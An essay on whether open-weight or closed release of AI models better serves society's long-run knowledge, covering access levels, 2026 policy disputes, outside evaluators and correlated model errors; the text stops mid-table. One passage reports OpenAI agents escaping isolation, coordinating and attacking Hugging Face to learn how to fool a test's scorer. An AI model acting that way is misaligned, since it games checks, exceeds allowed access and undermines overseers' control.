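# Whether open or closed release of advanced AI models better serves society's long-run knowledge

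## What open and closed release mean, and how to judge society's knowledge

Companies that build advanced AI models release them in two broad ways. Some release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Others release closed models, keeping the weights on their own machines and selling access over the internet. Millions of people now ask AI models questions they once took to a library, a colleague or a search engine, so the way developers release them affects how a society finds out what is true and corrects its mistakes. Most of the public argument is about security, trade and market power, but a release practice could be good for all three and still leave people knowing less in fifty years, or the reverse.

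### From closed to open

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. The training code feeds it a huge body of text and other material, called the training data, and adjusts the numbers after each prediction to make the next one slightly better. The final numbers are called the weights. An outsider who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. To rebuild the model or find out what went into it, they also need the training data and code.

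With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's computers and users never receive its weights. They send questions and get answers through a website or an API, a connection that lets their own software send the questions. The developer can log these exchanges, refuse to answer, and change or withdraw the model at any time.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open if its weights are available and treats the rest as a matter of degree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly holds that openness has several dimensions. The degree of openness matters because people need access for different purposes. Training data may help someone explain a model's outputs, but someone who wants to replicate the model needs nearly everything.

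Developers in 2026 use at least six arrangements for access to their models. The examples of an unreleased model, a hosted model and a model with unrestricted weights come from the May 2026 access labels in the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. The example of access for chosen organisations comes from *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson.

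| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Read what the developer publishes about it | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician |
| Selected organisations | Use it, if the developer agrees | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Hosted access for customers | Send questions and get answers | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Open weights, developer's own licence | Download, run and alter it within the licence's terms | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
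| Open weights, unrestricted licence | Download, run and alter it freely | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Fully open | All of that, and retrace or repeat the training | The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 |

People often call any of the last three "open source". CSET would keep that term for models whose licence meets the ten criteria that define open-source software. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) uses it for Kimi K3, but the developer's own description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, uses "open-weight". "Open-weight" is the safer term, since Moonshot wrote the licence itself and its description of the model offers no training data.

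Open weights also do not let everyone run a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, on their own computer. The best open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), so most people will use even an open model through someone else's servers. Those servers need not belong to the developer, because any firm with the hardware can host the model, alter it, or keep an old version running after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

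### Five measures of a society's knowledge

Long-run knowledge is what people and institutions can discover, retain and correct over decades or longer. This is too broad for a single measure, but five measures cover most of it.

Accuracy is how much of what people believe is true, with more weight on the beliefs they act on. Speed of correction is how long it takes, after an error first appears, for most people who believed it to drop it. This includes the time needed to notice the error and the time for the correction to reach them. Variety is how independent the errors in people's sources are. Ten assistants built on one set of weights add little variety, because they tend to share that model's mistakes. Spread is how many people can access and use what is known without asking permission. Growth is whether new knowledge keeps arriving, including answers to questions nobody had thought to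 ask.

Society's knowledge includes moral and philosophical understanding, which is harder to judge than scientific knowledge. Nobody can test a model's accuracy on what people owe to animals or future generations the way they can test it on chemistry. For centuries, most educated people in many countries accepted slavery, and the people who changed that view began as a minority with arguments. A practical test is therefore whether unpopular arguments can still reach people and change their minds. A release regime that made everyone better informed about medicine but froze moral opinion as it stood in 2026 would score badly on growth, and perhaps on accuracy too, though nobody alive today could prove that.

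Over decades, how fast a society corrects its errors and adds to its knowledge tends to matter more than how accurate it is at the start, so a release regime with better answers today can still be the worse one. Suppose one society is wrong about 5 per cent of the questions that matter and never improves, while another is wrong about 10 per cent and halves its errors every twenty years. They are level after twenty years, and after sixty the second society is wrong about only 1.25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out errors so damaging that no later correction makes up for them.

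A release regime can do better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on AI models for drug doses, and one widely used model gives a wrong dose for children. If every hospital uses the same hosted service, the developer can fix the error once, and every ward has the right dose the next morning. If the hospitals run their own copies of an open-weight model, many of them fine-tuned on local records, the fix reaches each hospital only when someone there installs it, and some never will. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the same point about security flaws, saying that users can keep running an old version after the developer has found something seriously wrong with it. The single hosted service therefore spreads a known correction faster, but it does worse on variety. Where hospitals use different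 models, two of them may give different doses, and the disagreement can prompt a pharmacist to look the dose up. With one service there is no second answer to prompt that check, and a mistaken fix also reaches every hospital by morning.

Adding up pluses and minuses will not settle such cases. CSET sorted the effects of open models under five priorities of its own (research, national security, oversight, safety, and the balance of power in the industry) and warned readers not to assume that the longer list matters more, because the entries differ in kind. The same is true of measures of knowledge. People who think the main danger is a shared error nobody notices will put variety first, while those who think most errors are known but slow to disappear will care more about how fast corrections spread.

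### One model, or the whole regime

Whether Moonshot should have published Kimi K3 is a separate question from whether the world should have a release regime, meaning a general practice set by law, custom or market, in which companies publish such models. People often argue as though answering either question also answered the other.

The answers can differ because a developer making a single decision takes everyone else's behaviour as given. If three comparable models can already be downloaded, a fourth adds little. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it, is small, and so is its marginal benefit. Every developer can reason this way and be right, yet their combined decisions still produce a very different world from one in which none of them had published. Publishing weights is also permanent, since nobody can recall the copies, while withholding them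 makes little lasting difference if a rival is about to publish.

The capability lag is the time that the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured it for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This criterion is lenient. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamplings. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the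 difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

These figures are probably too low. Epoch gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

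A company that keeps its best model closed delays comparable open weights by between four months and most of a year, which is very little on the scale of decades. But the lag is this short only because certain companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing strong models, and it would lengthen quickly if they stopped. The long-run effect of closed release therefore depends less on what OpenAI or Anthropic does with its next model than on whether anyone near the frontier keeps publishing models.

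### The position in late 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights for download on July 27, after Epoch's measurement had ended. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and uses 104 billion of them at each step. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, it trailed both, with 43.5 per cent against 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's own comparison calls for some caution, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 also ranked fourth worldwide on the index of Artificial Analysis, an outside testing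 firm.

The launch set off an argument in Washington. GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would block Americans without a licence from accessing their models. It also reported that the administration had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot denied the accusation.

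On July 24 a group of companies answered with an open letter against restrictions. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. By August 3 the letter had more than 270, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Most of the text concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own data, but some of it bears directly on knowledge. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many researchers find and repair flaws. They concede that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask for public investment in computing power and shared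 datasets, and for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

Google and OpenAI both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted when they joined in that support. A company can consistently want others to be free to publish weights while keeping its own best model closed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post a few days after it appeared. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, agrees that open weights widen access and give customers control, and says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. He rejects two claims he finds in the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears broad access would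 help attackers more, because a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but would exempt weaker models from startups and academics. On China, he also wants tighter limits on chip sales and action against industrial-scale distillation.

The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, although they did state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. Neither side wants to prohibit open weights, but they disagree about timing. The signatories would base protections on harms that have already appeared, while Amodei would test models before release. The difference is modest for a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw it, but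 testing published weights after release is too late to contain them.

Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Anthropic competes with open models on price. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, despite OpenAI's signature. In his post, Amodei denies that Anthropic has sought a ban. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic lobbied for restrictions short of a ban.

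China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly supported open release on July 17, the day after the Kimi K3 launch, when he called on an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who quotes the foreign ministry's text of the speech, warns against reading that line alone. Xi's next point was the need for security and controllability, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan that predates modern language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

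Beijing's later actions support him. Officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including model weights. A duty to register exports of these technologies took effect at once, and comments on the proposal closed on November 15. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would cover models that meet a threshold of two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, or rank among the world's top ten, if they were also trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls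 could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) instead lists training on such data as a separate trigger, along with training that takes 10^26 computing operations or more.

The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. It also lets foreign customers use a restricted Chinese model through a website or an API without an export licence. A company that needs permission to export weights therefore has a reason to sell hosted access instead. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. Alibaba may also have had commercial motives, so its decision is at most suggestive evidence of the draft's effect. Withholding the weights of flagship models would still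 lengthen the capability lag.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. By November, US officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were discussing a rule that would make American firms disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, and two House committee chairmen had opened an investigation into such use.

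In the firmest American step, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American processors on November 16, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. The rule targets the training of models rather than their publication. If it works, Chinese companies will have weaker models to release, whether or not they publish the weights.

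## Who can check how a model works

Limits on publishing weights would make it harder to check how a model works, even for people who do not want to build on it or sell it. Anyone with an account can question a hosted model, but finding out why it answers as it does, or whether last year's result about it still holds, usually requires more access.

### What each level of access allows

In the earlier example, a model gives hospitals a wrong drug dose for children. A university pharmacologist wants to know how often it makes this mistake, what causes it, and whether the developer's fix worked.

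With hosted access, she can send the question a thousand times in different wordings and count the wrong answers. If the error is dangerous, that may be enough to raise the alarm. But she is testing whatever the developer is running that day. If the errors stop next month, she cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model, gave it a hidden instruction about children, or filtered its answers.

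A researcher who has a model's weights can keep a copy that never changes and repeat her test on it in ten years. She can also read the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it chooses one. Two models may print the same wrong dose, but a model that gave it a probability of 51 per cent and the right dose 48 per cent has a different fault from a model that gave the wrong dose 99 per cent.

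With the weights, she can also look at activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between question and answer. The study of a model's inner workings is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its older tools is the probe, a small second model trained to tell from the activations alone whether, for example, the patient in the question is a child. If the probe succeeds, the information was present at that point in the network, but the model may not have used it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what such a result can prove. A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the dose changes.

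To learn where the wrong dose came from, she needs the training data. OLMoTrace, one of the tools that Barez and colleagues cover, searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with the model's output. A match can suggest a source but doesn't prove it, since the model may have learned the dose from paraphrases that the search missed. Other methods estimate how much the model's parameters would change if one document had more or less weight in training. The surest check is to retrain the model without the suspect document, which requires the training code and a great deal of computing power.

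| Test | Hosted access | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a result on the same version | Only while the developer keeps it running | Yes | Yes |
| Read output probabilities | In part, on some services | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and alter activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace an answer to training text | No | No | Yes, with some uncertainty |
| Repeat the training | No | No | Yes, at great cost |

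### The case against doing science on closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that closed models in their present form are generally unsuitable for research into how language models behave. They reason that researchers want a finding about a model to hold the next time somebody runs it, and perhaps for other models too. Researchers therefore need to know that the model hasn't changed, that the behaviour comes from the model and not from something around it, and that they can observe what their question requires. They usually can't be sure of any of these with a closed model.

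Developers change hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. On one test of whether a number is prime, performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions from its service, along with the original GPT-3. A reader who suspects that the researchers chose their numbers badly can no longer run a better test on those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can confirm or overturn the published result. The same is true of research on any hosted model once the developer retires the model.

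It is also hard to know what a test of a hosted product measures. The product may combine the language model with hidden instructions, web search, a calculator, safety filters and reasoning steps the user never sees. Small differences in instructions can change a model's behaviour a good deal, and most companies keep their chat products' instructions private. A product that beats another at arithmetic may have a better model or just a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

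Text output also leaves out much of what researchers measure. In one example used by Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water", since only leaves would work as stuffing, but the model's top answer may be neither word. Asking the model for the two probabilities does not help, because it cannot directly read them and may write plausible numbers instead. Some services report probabilities for the text they produce, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early AI21 Labs model, that lets users look up the probability of any word they choose.

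Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some research. A single success by a closed model shows that a task is possible, and a mathematician can check a proof regardless of what wrote it. Studies of how people react to AI should generally use the products people actually use. Closed models could in principle be used to evaluate models, compare them or explain their behaviour from outputs, but only if developers removed the obstacles. They are unsuitable for research on internal mechanisms. Open weights are enough for the work based on outputs and sometimes for research on internal mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be ready to reject papers that rely on closed models without justifying it.

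Much of this is an argument against the way companies run hosted services, and a company could answer it without publishing any weights by letting researchers name an exact version, keeping old versions running for years and reporting full probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does this with reliable assurances. Researchers can also study activations without downloading a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, gives them free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models, and a closed developer could in principle build something similar. Researchers would still have to trust the developer that nothing had changed, and they would lose access when it stopped paying for the machines.

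Their reply to the objection that the best models are closed is less convincing. They argue that reported performance is a poor reason to choose a closed model because the reports are unreliable. But hidden calculators are unlikely to explain all of open models' lag in capability, and some behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems. Researchers who used only open-weight models would learn about that behaviour months late, or never if no company released the weights of a model that showed it.

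### What published weights leave hidden

A model that saw the test questions during training will look better than it is, and the weights alone rarely reveal this. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Ai2 makes Olmo, so it has an interest in the story, but outsiders did the work, and anyone who doubts their finding can examine the same data.

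Few developers make it possible for outsiders to check how their models work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test data. Of the index's 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the research team gathered public information with some help from an AI agent, and checked the agent's findings by hand.

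Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gave developers an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may be because the team changed the indicators and made several stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last on 14. The scores are also becoming outdated, since the flagship models listed include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all have newer successors.

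In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones in every part of the index. The published averages work out to about 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the eight closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, account for the whole gap. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are among the most influential open developers and average 30, below the closed group. The type of customer may matter more than the type of release. The three highest-scoring developers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer keeps its weights closed.

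### Letting chosen outsiders in

Defenders of closed release can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the public needs the weights. A developer can give a few trusted evaluators access to information that a public download would not include. Closed laboratories also do some of the leading research on how models work internally, such as Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations. Anyone can try a published method on an open-weight model, so methods can spread even if the developer withholds its own weights. But outsiders can replicate findings about Claude itself only if Anthropic gives them access.

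The fullest trial of outside evaluation followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked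 so that they could fool it.

Publishing the weights would not have produced those records, which were logs of what an unreleased model had done inside a company. Someone with a copy of the weights could only have tried to reproduce the behavior. On this kind of question, a few people with deep access learned more than a very large number of people could have learned from the weights alone.

They also worked within tight limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed on seven questions with them, including one OpenAI had requested. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July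 13, the last day in scope.

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR warns that some of the resulting errors probably remain in the report.

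OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also disclosed that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their findings.

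The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and OpenAI twice asked the team back and gave it more data after it had pointed out gaps. One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, was therefore too harsh in saying that nobody could call such a report independent in any sense. But OpenAI controlled both the redactions and the next invitation, and the commenter is right about the incentive this creates, as METR more or less concedes. METR's list of what a full investigation needs, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, includes running the model, searching its training data, and removing suspected causes one at a time to see which matter. The team could do none of these for the main model.

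### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Amodei went further and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He said these evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI followed with a promise of "editorial independence". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared for their trade secrets. That fear is at least partly legitimate, but the facts a company most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

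Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The six employees still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture from a trusted inspector is strange, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its architecture too.

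Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss.

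On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The blogger praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The quoted terms support this criticism, since they grant access according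 to what each evaluation needs.

Contracts also depend on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who read the story have a reason to say less to outside evaluators.

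### Whether a few checkers are enough

To stop a dangerous model, it may be enough for six competent people to see the evidence and be able to raise an alarm. For a finding to become public knowledge, readers also need some way to check those people's work. Someone who doubts METR's figure of 700 agents cannot count them. METR was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation and at Anthropic, and is among OpenAI's four, so a question it doesn't think of could go unasked at both companies.

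The evaluators also look for specific problems. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and SecureBio's concerns chemical and biological weapons. These are sensible priorities, but nobody in these programmes is assigned to check whether a model slants its account of a war or gives weak versions of moral arguments that its developer dislikes. Such errors could seriously distort what a society believes over fifty years without ever counting as a safety incident. With open weights, a historian can investigate them without first persuading a company that they matter.

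Most people will never inspect a model, however it is released. They will trust experts, just as a reader who accepts the finding about Olmo 3 trusts Arb Research. But publishing a model lets a rival expert contradict the first one without the developer's permission, which greatly benefits even people who never open the files.

That benefit depends on experts using the access, and the record is mixed. Ai2 lists several studies that did. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo to study demographic bias in clinical applications, and to test whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another team used Olmo 3 and a search engine for its training text to study how models reason about drug names. But Ai2 chose these examples and makes Olmo, a fully open model, so the list cannot show how common such work is. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys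 that found the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing, even though open ones are free to download. They attribute this partly to convenience. Researchers need hardware and skill to run a large open model, but can use a closed one with just an account.

Most of the public does not use the models released with full training data and checkpoints, such as Olmo, Pythia and SmolLM. Scientists can study the effects of training data in these models, but they can apply the findings to GPT or Claude only by analogy, and the findings may not hold for those models.

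Published weights still have an advantage for long-term research. Apollo has four months at OpenAI and can examine only what OpenAI still keeps. A researcher in 2050 could use methods not yet invented to study Olmo 3, but she could study GPT-3.5 only if OpenAI had preserved it and given her access. Olmo 3 will also be available only if someone has stored a copy, which is why Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep their own.

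## Whether open release makes sources more varied

A researcher who has a model's weights can find an error she suspects. People tend to discover errors nobody suspected when two sources disagree and someone asks which is right. Supporters of open release expect more of these disagreements because more developers publish more models and people consult different ones, but this holds only if the models make different mistakes.

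### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group is more reliable than its members. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

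If five open-weight models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority answer would be right more often than a single closed model that is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of the models are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

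Now suppose the five models learned from much the same text. On any question, there is a probability c that they are all right or all wrong together, with an 80 per cent chance of being right. Otherwise they err independently. The majority's accuracy is then 0.942(1 − c) + 0.8c, or 0.942 − 0.142c, and the closed model is more accurate once c exceeds about 0.30.

| Probability of a shared draw (c) | Majority of five open models right | Single closed model right |
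|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 89.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 90% |

This result depends heavily on the closed model's ten-point lead. If the closed model were right 85 per cent of the time, the five open models would do better until c reached about 0.65. A longer capability lag therefore weakens the case for relying on several open models, even if their errors stay just as independent.

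### How far models share their errors

In this example c equals the ordinary correlation between two models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Across this test and two similar ones, the average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39. Those values would give the five open models an accuracy of 88.7 to 89.5 per cent, just short of the closed model's 90.

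A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine voters with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9 per cent of those, whereas independent voters who all agreed would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

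Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. Kohli calculates that such sentences account for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, and much less in the main test.

Li and Hai (2026) reached a similar result in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using a panel of 28 models, 20 of them open-weight. The models accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Li and Hai assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimated how closely two models' scores move together. For open-weight models from different families, this latent correlation averaged about 0.6. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, which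 is within Kohli's range.

At that level, even a very large committee of models keeps making mistakes. In Li and Hai's formula, its error approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, the limit is about 14 per cent, so a closed model that is right 90 per cent of the time would be more accurate than a committee of any number of these open models. But the correlation varied widely between pairs of models. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the correlations Li and Hai measured, the limit ranges from about 4 to 18 per cent, so a committee chosen for low correlation could still be more accurate than the closed model.

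Li and Hai also tested the same model several times with some randomness in its answers. The typical latent correlation between its votes was close to 1, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than a single vote. So if a hundred companies host unaltered copies of Kimi K3, the public gains more suppliers but no more independent opinions.

Competition between closed developers may not supply much variety either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events in 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. By the formula Kohli used, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured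 error, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Even so, someone who consulted all three would have received far fewer than three independent opinions.

Newer models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be because some benchmark questions have a wrong official answer, so good models that answer correctly are marked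 wrong together. If that is not the main cause, better models will make fewer errors, but other models will be less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### When a second opinion still helps

In most of these tests, a majority vote did no better than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 open and closed models. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models judging whether answers were correct, alone and in juries of three.

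| Test | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main sentence test, nine models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
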